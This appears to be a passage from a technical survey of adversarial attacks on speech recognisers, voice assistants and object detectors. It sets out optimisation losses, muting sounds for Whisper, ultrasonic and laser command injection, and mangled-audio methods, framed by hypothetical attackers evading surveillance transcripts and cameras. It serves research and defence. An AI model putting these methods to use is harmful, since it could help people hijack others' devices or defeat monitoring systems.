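With images, too, it is easier to attack through a digital file than through a printed and photographed picture. Chen and colleagues observe that a picture loses so little on the way to the camera that researchers can often ignore the loss, whereas sound echoes and fades with distance. Image attackers instead have to deal with changes in angle, distance and light, and with printers that don't reproduce colours exactly. Printed pictures can fool image classifiers too, so the differences from image classification are of degree, but they determine which attacks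 are possible.

The telephone line limits what the caller can do. A line that carries 8,000 samples a second can't carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz, and people can hear up to about 20,000. Ultrasonic commands, which have worked on voice assistants at close range, therefore wouldn't get through. Any perturbation has to lie in the same band as her voice, where her friend will hear it. But she doesn't have to account for room acoustics if she feeds the altered signal straight into the telephone.

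The pedestrian cannot submit a file. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* argues that changing pixel values would require hacking into the camera system, and that someone who can do that has simpler ways to keep himself out of the image. The pedestrian has to put the perturbation on his clothes and let the camera photograph it from wherever the camera is mounted. He therefore cannot use most of the attacks in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, including all those that spread a faint perturbation over the whole image.

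Attacks played through the air also work only some of the time. Zhan and colleagues note that of two recordings that both count as successful, one may work once in 100 attempts and the other ten times. Someone who wants a voice assistant to open a door can play the better recording until it works. If each attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, though people in the room may notice the repeated noise. The caller and the pedestrian can't undo a failure by trying again once the name is in the transcript or the face is on the operator's screen.

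## Attacks computed through the speech model

An attacker who has a speech recogniser's weights can compute how each sample of a recording affects the probability of any sentence. This takes 80,000 derivatives for a five-second command. The chain rule gives all of them in one backward pass from the loss for the target sentence, through the network and the feature extraction, to the waveform.

The pass begins with the frame probabilities. In the two-frame recording used earlier to explain CTC, "a" has probability p₁ = 0.4 in the first frame and p₂ = 0.3 in the second, so the text "a" has probability p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ = 0.58. The derivative of the CTC loss is −(1 − p₂)/0.58 = −1.21 with respect to p₁ and −(1 − p₁)/0.58 = −1.03 with respect to p₂. Raising p₁ therefore lowers the loss slightly faster than raising p₂, and the optimiser gives the first frame more weight.

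Backpropagation carries these derivatives through the network as in training, but continues past the first layer to the features. Each feature is the logarithm of E, the energy that one mel filter collects, and E is a sum of |X(k)|² over the frequency bands with weights wₖ. For a sample x(n) in the frame,

derivative of ln E with respect to x(n) = (2/E) · Σ wₖ · Re( X(k)* · e^(−j2πkn/N) )

where Re takes the real part and X(k)* is the complex conjugate of X(k). Because of the division by E, the same change to the waveform tends to move a feature more where the filter collects little energy. Frames overlap, so a sample usually belongs to more than one, and the attacker adds up its derivatives from each.

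### Early attacks, 2017 to 2019

Most of the recognisers that attacks from these years targeted are no longer current. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, describe a shift from recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one frame to the next, to transformers, which compare all the frames of a recording at once. They point out that a weakness in one generation does not necessarily exist in the next. Later attacks still use much of the early method, though.

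Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that outputs letter probabilities 50 times a second and learns from the CTC loss. They solved

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

Loudness here is the perturbation's highest peak relative to the recording's, measured in decibels (dB). At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB a hundredth. Minimising the peak directly tends to make the optimiser oscillate, so Carlini and Wagner set a high limit τ on the peak and lowered it each time they found a solution, until they could find no more.

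They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and chose ten incorrect target sentences at random for each. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the target sentence. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was about 1/35 of the recording's, though the middle 95% ranged from −15 to −45 dB. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card processed ten at once. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Producing an empty transcript was easier than producing any sentence and required distortion below −45 dB. Making the model transcribe classical music as a sentence required −20 dB and up to 20,000 optimisation steps instead of 5,000.

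The CTC loss wastes some of this effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change. But the loss keeps falling as the "A" becomes more certain, so the optimiser goes on altering the sound there. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried a different loss for each frame:

frame loss = max( highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol, 0 )

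The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which would reward the wrong symbol. If the target symbol scores 0.3 and its closest rival 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Once the target leads, the loss is zero, and pushing that frame further doesn't reduce it. Each frame has its own weight c because some letters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight would have to be set for the hardest.

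This loss requires the attacker to know which symbol belongs in which frame, and trying every alignment would take far too long. Carlini and Wagner ran the CTC attack first, took the most likely symbol in each frame of the result, and kept that alignment fixed for a second round. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude. But the new examples are certain to work only against greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly.

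For both kinds of example, random noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech removed the target sentence from the transcript. An example that withstood such noise needed about 10 dB more distortion, and one that withstood MP3 compression needed about 15 dB more. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker. Later attacks also used psychoacoustic hiding, which places the perturbation where louder sounds mask it.

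Six months before Carlini and Wagner, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, had tried to attack the word error rate itself. The word error rate changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Their substitute is

Houdini loss = P( γ > score of correct text − score of wrong text ) · word error rate of the wrong text

where γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the wrong text has a word error rate of 50%. While the correct text leads by 1, the probability is 0.16 and the loss 0.08. When the wrong text leads by 2, the probability is 0.98 and the loss 0.49, close to the true error rate. The loss is smooth in the scores, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

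Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on a recurrent recogniser with a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. With the smallest perturbation they tried, Houdini produced 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack with the CTC loss. Their targeted attacks went less well. When they tried to make the recogniser transcribe a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" as "a green thank saint frenzier", it produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", and targets that sounded less like the original failed. This partial success probably explains why the surveys disagree on whether Houdini is a targeted attack. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech than on vision systems, but the 1,000 successes on DeepSpeech suggest that their method caused much of the difficulty.

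A recogniser that doesn't output letters needs another loss again. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit whose network estimates, for every frame, the probabilities of thousands of numbered states. A phoneme corresponds to a short sequence of states, and a search with a language model turns the states into words. The first sound of "Echo", for instance, appears as state 6383 followed by several frames of state 5760. Yuan and colleagues synthesised a spoken command, ran it through Kaldi and wrote down the most likely state in each frame, b. They then altered a song until its states g(x + δ) matched:

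minimise over δ: ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁, with no sample changed by more than a fixed limit

Taken literally, this formula has no useful gradient. The most likely state changes in jumps, and the state numbers are only labels, so state 5760 is no closer in sound to 5761 than to 8335. A working optimiser needs the probabilities of the states. The idea is still valid, because Kaldi's search already turns the sequence b into the command, and the attacker doesn't have to differentiate the search. Yuan and colleagues also shortened each phoneme, since recognisers typically need only three or four frames to identify one, while people need six or more.

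Yuan and colleagues hid 12 commands in 26 songs, producing more than 200 altered songs, and Kaldi recognised every word of the commands when it received the files directly. Each altered song took one to two hours to make. The perturbations were much larger than those on DeepSpeech, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 to 18.6 dB. This ratio compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation, so a higher figure means a fainter perturbation. Yuan and colleagues describe the change as less than 4%, which is correct for energy, but a perturbation with 4% of a song's energy has 20% of its amplitude.

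Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used no gradients. They believed there was no efficient way to compute derivatives through the feature extraction, but Carlini and Wagner later found one. Their genetic algorithm starts with many copies of a recording, each with random noise in the eight least significant bits of some of its 16-bit samples. It scores each copy by the probability the model gives to the target word and picks parents, favouring high scorers. It then mixes pairs of parents into new copies, adds a little more noise to some, and repeats this up to 500 times.

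Alzantot and colleagues took 500 one-second clips of words such as "yes", "stop" and "left" and tried to make the model mistake each clip for each of the nine other words. Of the 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded, and the median time was 37 seconds. However, the model is a classifier that picks one label from a short list, and the algorithm requires the probability of the target label after every change. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the attack would work on whole sentences, because a target sentence starts with a probability close to zero and commercial services often don't report probabilities.

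All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every recording. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) looked for a single perturbation that would spoil the transcription of any recording. The algorithm goes through a set of training clips one by one. If DeepSpeech still transcribes a clip roughly correctly with the current perturbation v, the algorithm uses the gradient of the CTC loss to find a small addition that pushes the transcript away from the original. It then adds this to v and reduces any value above the limit to the limit.

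Neekhara and colleagues trained on 5,000 clips and counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcript by at least half its length in characters. On unseen clips, the perturbation succeeded 89% of the time at −32 dB and 56% of the time at −42 dB. This answered a question that Carlini and Wagner had left open, but only for untargeted attacks. The perturbation would suit the caller from the previous section, who has no time to compute anything while she speaks. But it lasts only about nine seconds, so she would have to repeat it. Neekhara and colleagues also always started it at the same time as the clip.

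### Attacks on Whisper and other transformers

An encoder-decoder model has no alignment to choose, because its decoder writes one token at a time. The attacker adds up the losses of the target's tokens. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that this sum, divided by the number of tokens, worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was especially hard to change. Counting the first token's loss twice solved the problem. The first token is probably harder because the decoder has no earlier target words to build on, while for later tokens it does, and its built-in language model then helps the attacker.

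Two white-box attacks were run on recordings from LibriSpeech. The untargeted attack used projected gradient descent on 75 recordings, with 200 steps each. The targeted attack tried to get 17 recordings transcribed as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". It used up to 2,000 steps, which took about 25 minutes per recording on the medium-sized model. A transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained only on LibriSpeech, was also attacked for comparison. Models with ".en" in their names handle only English.

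| Model | Word error rate, no attack | With white noise as loud as the speech | With untargeted attack at 35 dB | Targeted successes out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 17 |
| Whisper tiny.en | 3.4% | 89.6% | 99.0% | 16 |
| Whisper base.en | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 17 |
| Whisper small.en | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 14 |
| Whisper medium.en | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 13 |
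| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 14 |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 13 |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 9 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 11 |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 14 |

A perturbation at 35 dB has about 1/3,000 of the energy of the speech. It caused more errors on the large model than random noise with as much energy as the speech. Whisper's very large training set made it much more robust to noise than the SpeechBrain model, but the SpeechBrain model did about as well as Whisper small against the untargeted attack. Larger Whisper models were more robust than smaller ones, although a word error rate of 45% would still make a transcript nearly useless.

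Olivier and Raj suggest that training on many languages makes targeted attacks harder. Consistent with this, their attacks succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on English-only models and 61 of 85 on multilingual ones. But they tested every model on the same 17 recordings, so a single recording changes a model's success rate by about six percentage points. They also state that they counted only successes above 30 dB, yet the successes on the medium and large multilingual models average 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so they must have counted some below the threshold.

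Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection, an ordinary classifier that runs before transcription. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 steps and a perturbation at 45 dB to make the medium model detect the wrong language. Its word error rate rose above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data, and by 16 to 60 percentage points on English and Italian. A single universal perturbation computed from 70 sentences raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points.

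Whisper stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a short sound that makes this token come first:

maximise over the sound a: Σ ln P( first token = end of text | a followed by recording i )

The sum runs over 2,864 training recordings from LibriSpeech. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and no sample may exceed 2% of full scale. It comes before the speech, which is unchanged. To get an empty transcript with CTC, an attacker has to suppress the letters in every frame, but here a single wrong decision is enough.

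Raina and colleagues computed one sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. On unseen LibriSpeech recordings, the sounds made the models output no text in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases, and a random sound of the same length never did. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even there Whisper left out much of the text. On TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, the sounds worked at least 92.4% of the time. They were less effective when Whisper translated speech instead of transcribing it. The medium model output no text for 51% of German recordings but only 11% of French ones. Raina and colleagues didn't test the large model. A sound computed for one model is unlikely to work on another unless the attacker trains it on both.

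The caller could play such a sound before speaking if she knew which Whisper model the surveillance system used. But Whisper processes audio 30 seconds at a time, so she would probably have to replay it for each new segment of the call.

In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) examined how faint and short the sound can be. They used 500 recordings of TED talks for training and 250 for testing, and included only the tiny.en and small.en models. At a quarter of Raina and colleagues' amplitude limit, the sound still silenced tiny.en every time and small.en in 98% of cases. At that amplitude and a length of 0.4 seconds, the rates were 80% for tiny.en and 95% for small.en.

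They then relaxed the goal to partial suppression, in which the end-of-text token only has to become likely, but at each of the first few positions instead of just the first. With a 0.4-second sound, this looser goal silenced tiny.en completely more often than the strict one, in 98% of cases instead of 80%. It never silenced small.en, because the training didn't converge. Wong and Shen suggest that partial suppression also works with even fainter sounds, based on a run in which tiny.en had a word error rate of 97% but still wrote 110 words per recording, compared with 122 normally. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile, and Wong and Shen ran most experiments only once, so the evidence for partial suppression is weak.

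Xie and colleagues adapt the perturbation to what the speaker is likely to say next, rather than using a fixed sound. Their attack transcribes the first few seconds of a recording, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts how the sentence will continue. A network then uses the sound and the predicted text to generate a three-second perturbation, in 0.6 seconds on average. The target was Wav2Vec 2.0, a transformer that outputs letters with CTC. At 20 dB, the attack raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate on LibriSpeech from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate from the best earlier attack on live speech.

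With no delay between receiving audio and attacking, the method beat projected gradient descent that had the complete recording. An attack with less information can't beat the best possible attack with more, so the gradient descent must have stopped well short of the best perturbation. The comparison with the earlier live attack is more informative because neither attack had access to later audio.

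Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, published in June, don't add anything to the waveform. They pass the recording through WavLM, a network that turns speech into features describing its sounds, change the features slightly, and have a vocoder, a network that generates speech from features, produce a new recording:

altered recording = V( E(x) + δ ), with ‖δ‖ at most about 10% of ‖E(x)‖

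Here E is WavLM and V is the vocoder, and both stay fixed during the attack. The gradient runs from Whisper through the vocoder to the features, and 50 steps take about ten seconds. Minimizing the loss lowers the probability of the correct transcript. The loss also penalizes abrupt changes in the features between frames and extra energy above 6,000 hertz. The new waveform may differ greatly from the old one at every sample and still sound like ordinary speech.

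On 999 LibriSpeech recordings, the attack raised the word error rate of Whisper small from 4.75% to 75.4%. On AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin speech, it raised the character error rate of a version of the model adapted to Mandarin from 6.3% to 72.3%. People who transcribed the altered English recordings had a word error rate of 5.5%. Resynthesis itself does little harm, since the error rate without the attack loss was only 6.6%.

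On an unprotected model, this attack isn't the strongest. In the same tests, the muting sound reached 99.5% and the best attack on the waveform 78.8%. But it did far better than the other attacks on versions of Whisper small trained to resist perturbations of the waveform. It caused error rates of 67% to 71% on those models, while no other attack exceeded 40%. Liao and colleagues only tried to cause errors, so it remains open whether the method could produce a chosen sentence.

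### Do recurrent networks and beam search protect a recogniser?

Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that speech is harder to attack than images, partly because the attacker must deal with all of a recurrent network's time steps at once and partly because a beam search converts the network's output into text. Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had reached all 1,000 of their targets on DeepSpeech, a recurrent network. That result is evidence against the claim if "harder" means that a white-box attacker often fails.

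The claim fits the evidence better if "harder" means more computation. Carlini and Wagner also tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step. The loss fell at first but levelled off while the transcription was still far from the target sentence, so the method could cause errors but not produce a chosen text. They attributed this to the feature extraction and the many iterations of the recurrent network, which make the loss too curved for a single straight step.

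If recurrence were the main obstacle, targeted attacks should have become easier with the move to transformers. They succeeded in all 17 attempts on the SpeechBrain transformer, but in only 121 of 153 on the nine Whisper models, even with thousands of steps and the extra weight on the first token. Whisper is thus no easier to attack than DeepSpeech. The comparison is rough, because the models also differ in size and training data, and the two teams used different recordings, targets and measures of loudness. Whisper's decoder also feeds each token into the next step, so some dependence on earlier steps remains. A fair test would be to train a recurrent network and a transformer on the same data and run the same targeted attack on both.

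Beam search has no gradient, but an attacker can still influence its result. It looks for the most probable text, and minimizing the attacker's loss directly raises the probability of the target text. If that probability exceeds one half, which a CTC loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees, no other text can be more likely. A much lower probability is usually enough. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the target appeared once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, presumably because every other sentence was even less likely.

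Olivier and Raj, and Raina and colleagues, left Whisper's beam search at its default of five candidates and computed their gradients without it. Yuan and colleagues got their commands through Kaldi's search, which includes a language model. Beam search clearly hindered only Carlini and Wagner's refined attack, which fixes one alignment in advance. An attacker facing a beam search can go back to the plain CTC loss, but this makes the perturbation about 7 dB louder, or a little more than twice the amplitude.

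## Attacks on speech systems outside the neural network

Gradient attacks need a recogniser's weights, which companies such as Amazon and Apple keep secret for Alexa and Siri. However, a spoken command passes through a microphone, filters and feature extraction before it reaches the neural network, and other software acts on the text the network produces. These stages vary less between products than the networks do, and an attacker can study them in a textbook or by buying a device.

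### The microphone

Ideally, a microphone's voltage is proportional to the air pressure. Real microphones deviate slightly, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the deviation with a squared term:

output = A · s + B · s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B depend on the hardware. Squaring a sum of two tones creates new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies. If the sound contains tones at 30,000 and 31,000 hertz, which nobody can hear, the output also contains one at 1,000 hertz. The device then filters out everything above about 20,000 hertz, but the new tone lies below that limit and gets through. In this way ultrasound can produce a whole spoken command inside the device while the room stays silent.

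Zhang and colleagues tried this on seven recognisers and 16 device models, and counted a command as successful only if every word was right. The maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. They write that the commands worked on all the hardware, although in their own results an iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake-up phrase. The device mattered more than the recogniser. Siri responded at 175 centimetres on an iPhone 4s but at only 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a similar attack that always worked on an Android phone at 3 metres and worked 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

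Raising the power of an ultrasound attack doesn't extend its range much, because loudspeakers distort the signal in the same way as microphones and start to play the command audibly. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best earlier ultrasound attack spread its signal over 61 speakers to avoid this and still reached only 7.6 metres.

Sugawara and colleagues used light instead. They aimed a laser at the microphone's opening and varied its brightness to match the sound wave of a command, and the microphone responded as if to sound. They opened up a microphone to find out why. Light on its chip induced a current, and this signal disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque epoxy. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably because it made the membrane vibrate.

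Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the microphones of 17 devices with Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all the test commands correctly three times in a row. At 60 milliwatts, the attack worked on every device from at least 5 metres away. The often-quoted range of 110 metres was the length of the corridor they used for testing. Only two smart speakers responded at that distance to 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States. The range for phones was only 5 to 10 metres, even at 60 milliwatts. Phones also check who is speaking, so the researchers used recordings of the voice they had set the phones up with. The attacker needs a line of sight to the microphone, but a closed window doesn't stop the beam.

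In both ultrasound and light attacks, the neural network transcribes the command correctly, so making the network more robust would not help. A defence has to establish where the signal came from. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023), for example, looks for traces a laser leaves in the recording.

### Commands that people hear as noise

Because feature extraction discards the phase, different sounds can have the same features. For example, the Fourier transform of a frame with samples 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives four bands with strengths of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The reversed frame, 4, 3, 2 and 1, has the same strengths.

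Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles*, asked whether attackers could exploit differences between human and machine hearing. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, extended the idea by producing commands that people couldn't understand but devices still carried out. They developed one version of the attack for attackers who know how the recogniser works and another for those who don't.

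Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, distort the waveform with simple operations. They reverse short stretches of it, scramble the phase, add high tones that the recogniser will filter out, or speed up the speech. The reversed stretches don't line up with the recogniser's frames, so the features are similar to those of the original audio but not identical. The attacker makes versions with different amounts of distortion, sends them to the recogniser, and keeps the worst-sounding one that it still transcribes correctly.

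This attack worked for every phrase on all 12 systems tested, ten speech recognisers and two services that identify speakers. Seven of the systems were commercial, and these took fewer than ten queries each. Making one version of a phrase took a fraction of a second, and finding the first that worked took a few minutes. The phrases were short, such as "pay money" and "open the door". When a loudspeaker played four phrases to each of six recognisers from a foot away, 20 of the 24 attempts succeeded. Four of those successes were on a version of Kaldi, where the attack failed with the most distorted recordings but worked with milder ones.

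It is less certain that people hear only noise. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues ran no listening test. They argued from established research on hearing that their recordings must be hard to understand, and considered online tests too uncontrolled to be very useful. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, used commands of this type as a case study and concluded that comparisons of human and machine perception can underestimate how much the two overlap. People know more about what they perceive than they can report, so a listener who can't write down the words may still notice a voice in the noise.

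### Clear speech that the machine gets wrong

The opposite attack removes parts of the sound that people don't need. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, and the title refers to a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville". The attack splits a recording into its frequency components, deletes those weaker than a threshold and puts the rest back together.

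A higher threshold causes more errors but also does more audible damage, so the attacker looks for the lowest one that works. After each query, the attacker raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct and lowers it if it is wrong. Each query halves the remaining range, so 15 queries, the maximum in these tests, can single out one of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings.

The attack targeted six speech recognisers and one speaker identification service. In a test on the 1,000 most common English words, it eventually made each of five recognisers get at least 85% wrong, while adding less distortion than an ordinary mobile phone codec. Altering a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, could also cause errors in the words after it. Google's recogniser transcribed "The emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple".

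This attack suits the caller who wants to keep her words out of a surveillance system's transcripts. The calculation is fast enough for a live conversation, and altered recordings still caused errors after passing through a real mobile network. But she can't query the surveillance system, so she has to choose the threshold in advance. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues estimate that recordings made to fool Google's telephone model would fool the other recognisers 42% to 87% of the time. They counted how many recordings were at least as distorted as the average successful attack on each of the other recognisers, but didn't play the recordings to those recognisers. The estimate is therefore uncertain, because two equally distorted recordings can have different effects.

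Her friend on the other end would probably understand most of what she says. In a telephone test with 61 people, accuracy was 98% on unaltered speech and 90% on altered speech. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues call the difference (p = 0.024) not significant because they had set a threshold of p < 0.01, but it would be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

### Names that sound alike

The malicious Alexa add-ons mentioned earlier work because users open applications by name. A user can ask for a trusted application and get a malicious one whose name sounds similar. Amazon calls Alexa's applications "skills", so researchers call this attack skill squatting. Chen and colleagues describe a study of Alexa's recognition errors that showed the attack was possible, and a later tool that searches for such errors systematically.

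Squatting doesn't alter any sound, so strictly speaking it involves no adversarial example. Abdullah and colleagues note that recognisers confuse words like "flour" and "flower" mainly when they occur alone, because a sentence such as "which flowers grow in the summer" provides context. A request to open an application usually provides very little. Chen and colleagues think few researchers attack the language stage because most of its language models have no usable gradient, but squatting doesn't need one.

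### Are these attacks more practical than gradient attacks?

The table compares these attacks with three that use gradients. One of them, Devil's Whisper, computes its perturbations on a surrogate model and took 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, according to the survey by Abdullah and colleagues.

| Attack | Exploits | Systems tested | Queries | Time to prepare | People hear | Attacker chooses the words |
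|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Microphone | 7 recognisers, 16 device models | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing | Yes |
| Light Commands | Microphone | 17 devices | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing | Yes |
| Hidden Voice Commands | Features | 2 | Not reported | 32 hours or more for one version | Noise | Yes |
| Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues | Features | 12 | Under 10 on commercial systems | Seconds to minutes | Noise | Yes |
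| Kenansville | Features | 7 | Up to 15 | Seconds | Clear speech | No |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | 1 | Needs the weights | About an hour | Almost unchanged speech | Yes |
| CommanderSong | Gradients | 2 | Needs the weights | One to two hours | A song | Yes |
| Devil's Whisper | Gradients | 3 | 1,500 | 4.6 hours | Music or speech | Yes |

(The 32 hours belong to the white-box version of Hidden Voice Commands according to Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, but to the black-box version according to the survey.)

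The survey uses the term "signal-processing attack" only for Kenansville and the mangled commands of 2019, and ranks these two as more practical than gradient attacks. They need no model weights and have worked on more systems. They also need few queries, which lowers the cost and the risk that the operator notices. According to the survey, they are guaranteed to succeed on any recording, whereas an optimiser can get stuck. This guarantee means little for Kenansville, because any recogniser will fail if the attacker deletes enough of the sound, and the attack matters only if a person can still understand what remains.

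The evidence for the ranking is also rather narrow. Both attacks come from the survey's lead author and his colleagues, and both have easier tasks than the gradient attacks. Kenansville succeeds if the recogniser makes any error, and the mangled commands start from a recording of the words that the recogniser should output. By contrast, CommanderSong makes a recogniser find a command in a song. The survey acknowledges that no signal-processing attack has produced a chosen command inside audio that sounds clean.

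This is probably because steering the features towards a particular sentence takes some knowledge of how the network responds to them, from gradients or a great many queries. An attacker who knows only the feature extraction can keep the features of a command and make the sound unintelligible to people, or keep the speech clear and disturb the features more or less at random. The ranking is therefore right for the caller and for someone who can play strange noises next to a smart speaker, but someone who wants to hide a command in a song on the radio still needs a gradient attack.

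### Recognisers that learn their own features

If these attacks exploit hand-written feature extraction, they might fail on a recogniser that learns its features from data. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues say that their mangled commands work on such a recogniser too, because they worked on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which the team describes as having no predefined signal processing. But the same team says that the network receives spectrograms, which already leave out the phase, and Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, writing later the same year, say that Mozilla's version uses standard mel-based features. The DeepSpeech test therefore doesn't show that mangled commands work without a fixed first stage.

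The evidence for Kenansville is better. Deep Speech 2 also starts from a spectrogram but learns its features in convolutional layers, and the attack still caused errors. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for original and altered words. The difference was largest in the convolutional layers and shrank in the recurrent ones, so they attribute the weakness to the learned features. This is modest support, because a change to the input is likely to have its largest effect in the layers near the input. After an attack on a single speech sound, Deep Speech 2's transcripts stayed closer to the originals than Deep Speech 1's, with a similarity of 0.7 against 0.4, where 1 means the same words. Learned features may have helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

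Among newer recognisers, Whisper still takes mel features as input, which discard phase, so it keeps the weakness that mangled commands exploit. Wav2Vec 2.0 takes the raw waveform, so its network receives different inputs for two sounds that differ only in phase. It may have learned to ignore phase, but its design doesn't guarantee that. The 2019 tests predate both models, so they can't show whether mangled commands work on either. Google's telephone model, trained on noisy calls, withstood Kenansville better than Google's standard model, so Whisper's large and varied training set may also help. The microphone attacks don't depend on these differences, because they deliver a normal command to whatever recogniser the device uses.

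### Rescaling attacks on images

Attackers can also target image systems before the neural network. Most image classifiers take pictures of one fixed size, so the system has to shrink larger ones first. Chen and colleagues describe attacks on this step, in which a picture shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking. Like the attacks with mangled speech, these work whatever network comes next. For example, if a program shrinks a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction, it uses only 1% of the pixels. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the whole small picture, while the large one looks nearly the same. The survey by Abdullah and colleagues, however, calls signal-processing attacks unique to speech so far, on the grounds that image classifiers almost always work directly on pixels.

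Chen and colleagues suggest trying the same attack on audio. Some recognisers, including one of Kaldi's, take audio at 8,000 samples a second and down-sample recordings made at a higher rate. In 2021 they knew of no such attack, and down-sampling had been discussed only as a defence, because it damages the perturbations that gradient attacks add.

The analogy has limits, because going from 16,000 samples to 8,000 keeps half of them, which leaves an attacker much less room than the picture does. A well-built system also filters out the frequencies that the lower rate can't represent before it drops any samples. Without that filter, a tone at 7,000 hertz would turn up at 1,000 hertz, much as ultrasound can turn up as audible sound in a microphone's output. An attack of this kind would therefore depend on careless down-sampling. Attacks on image scaling have a similar dependence, since a program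 that averages all the pixels in each block gives the attacker far less control.

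## Attacks on the parts of an object detector

To hide an object from a detector, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box that could reveal it. YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO and a common target in attack papers, predicts three boxes for each cell of three grids (13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52), for a total of 10,647 boxes per image. Many more boxes are possible, because any two rows and two columns of pixels define one. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 90 billion possible boxes. An attacker can compute gradients for only a few of these, and the perturbation may change which ones the detector considers.

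Each step between the image and the final list of boxes has its own loss that an attacker can use. Of the 23 attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' table, 20 change the class scores, often together with something else. Three interfere with the region proposals and two with non-maximum suppression.

### Class scores

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated detection as many classifications at once. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, targets Faster R-CNN and lowers

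DAG loss = Σ (score of the correct class − score of a wrong class), summed over the active proposals

A proposal is active as long as the network still labels it correctly. If one scores 6 for "dog" and 1 for its assigned wrong class, "train", it adds 5 to the loss, and it drops out of the sum once any other class overtakes "dog". Carlini and Wagner's loss for single audio frames saves effort similarly. DAG assigns the wrong classes by randomly reshuffling the class list for each image, so it tries to turn all the dogs in one picture into, say, trains. It aims at a particular wrong label but accepts any, which may be why Nguyen and colleagues call it targeted while *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls it untargeted.

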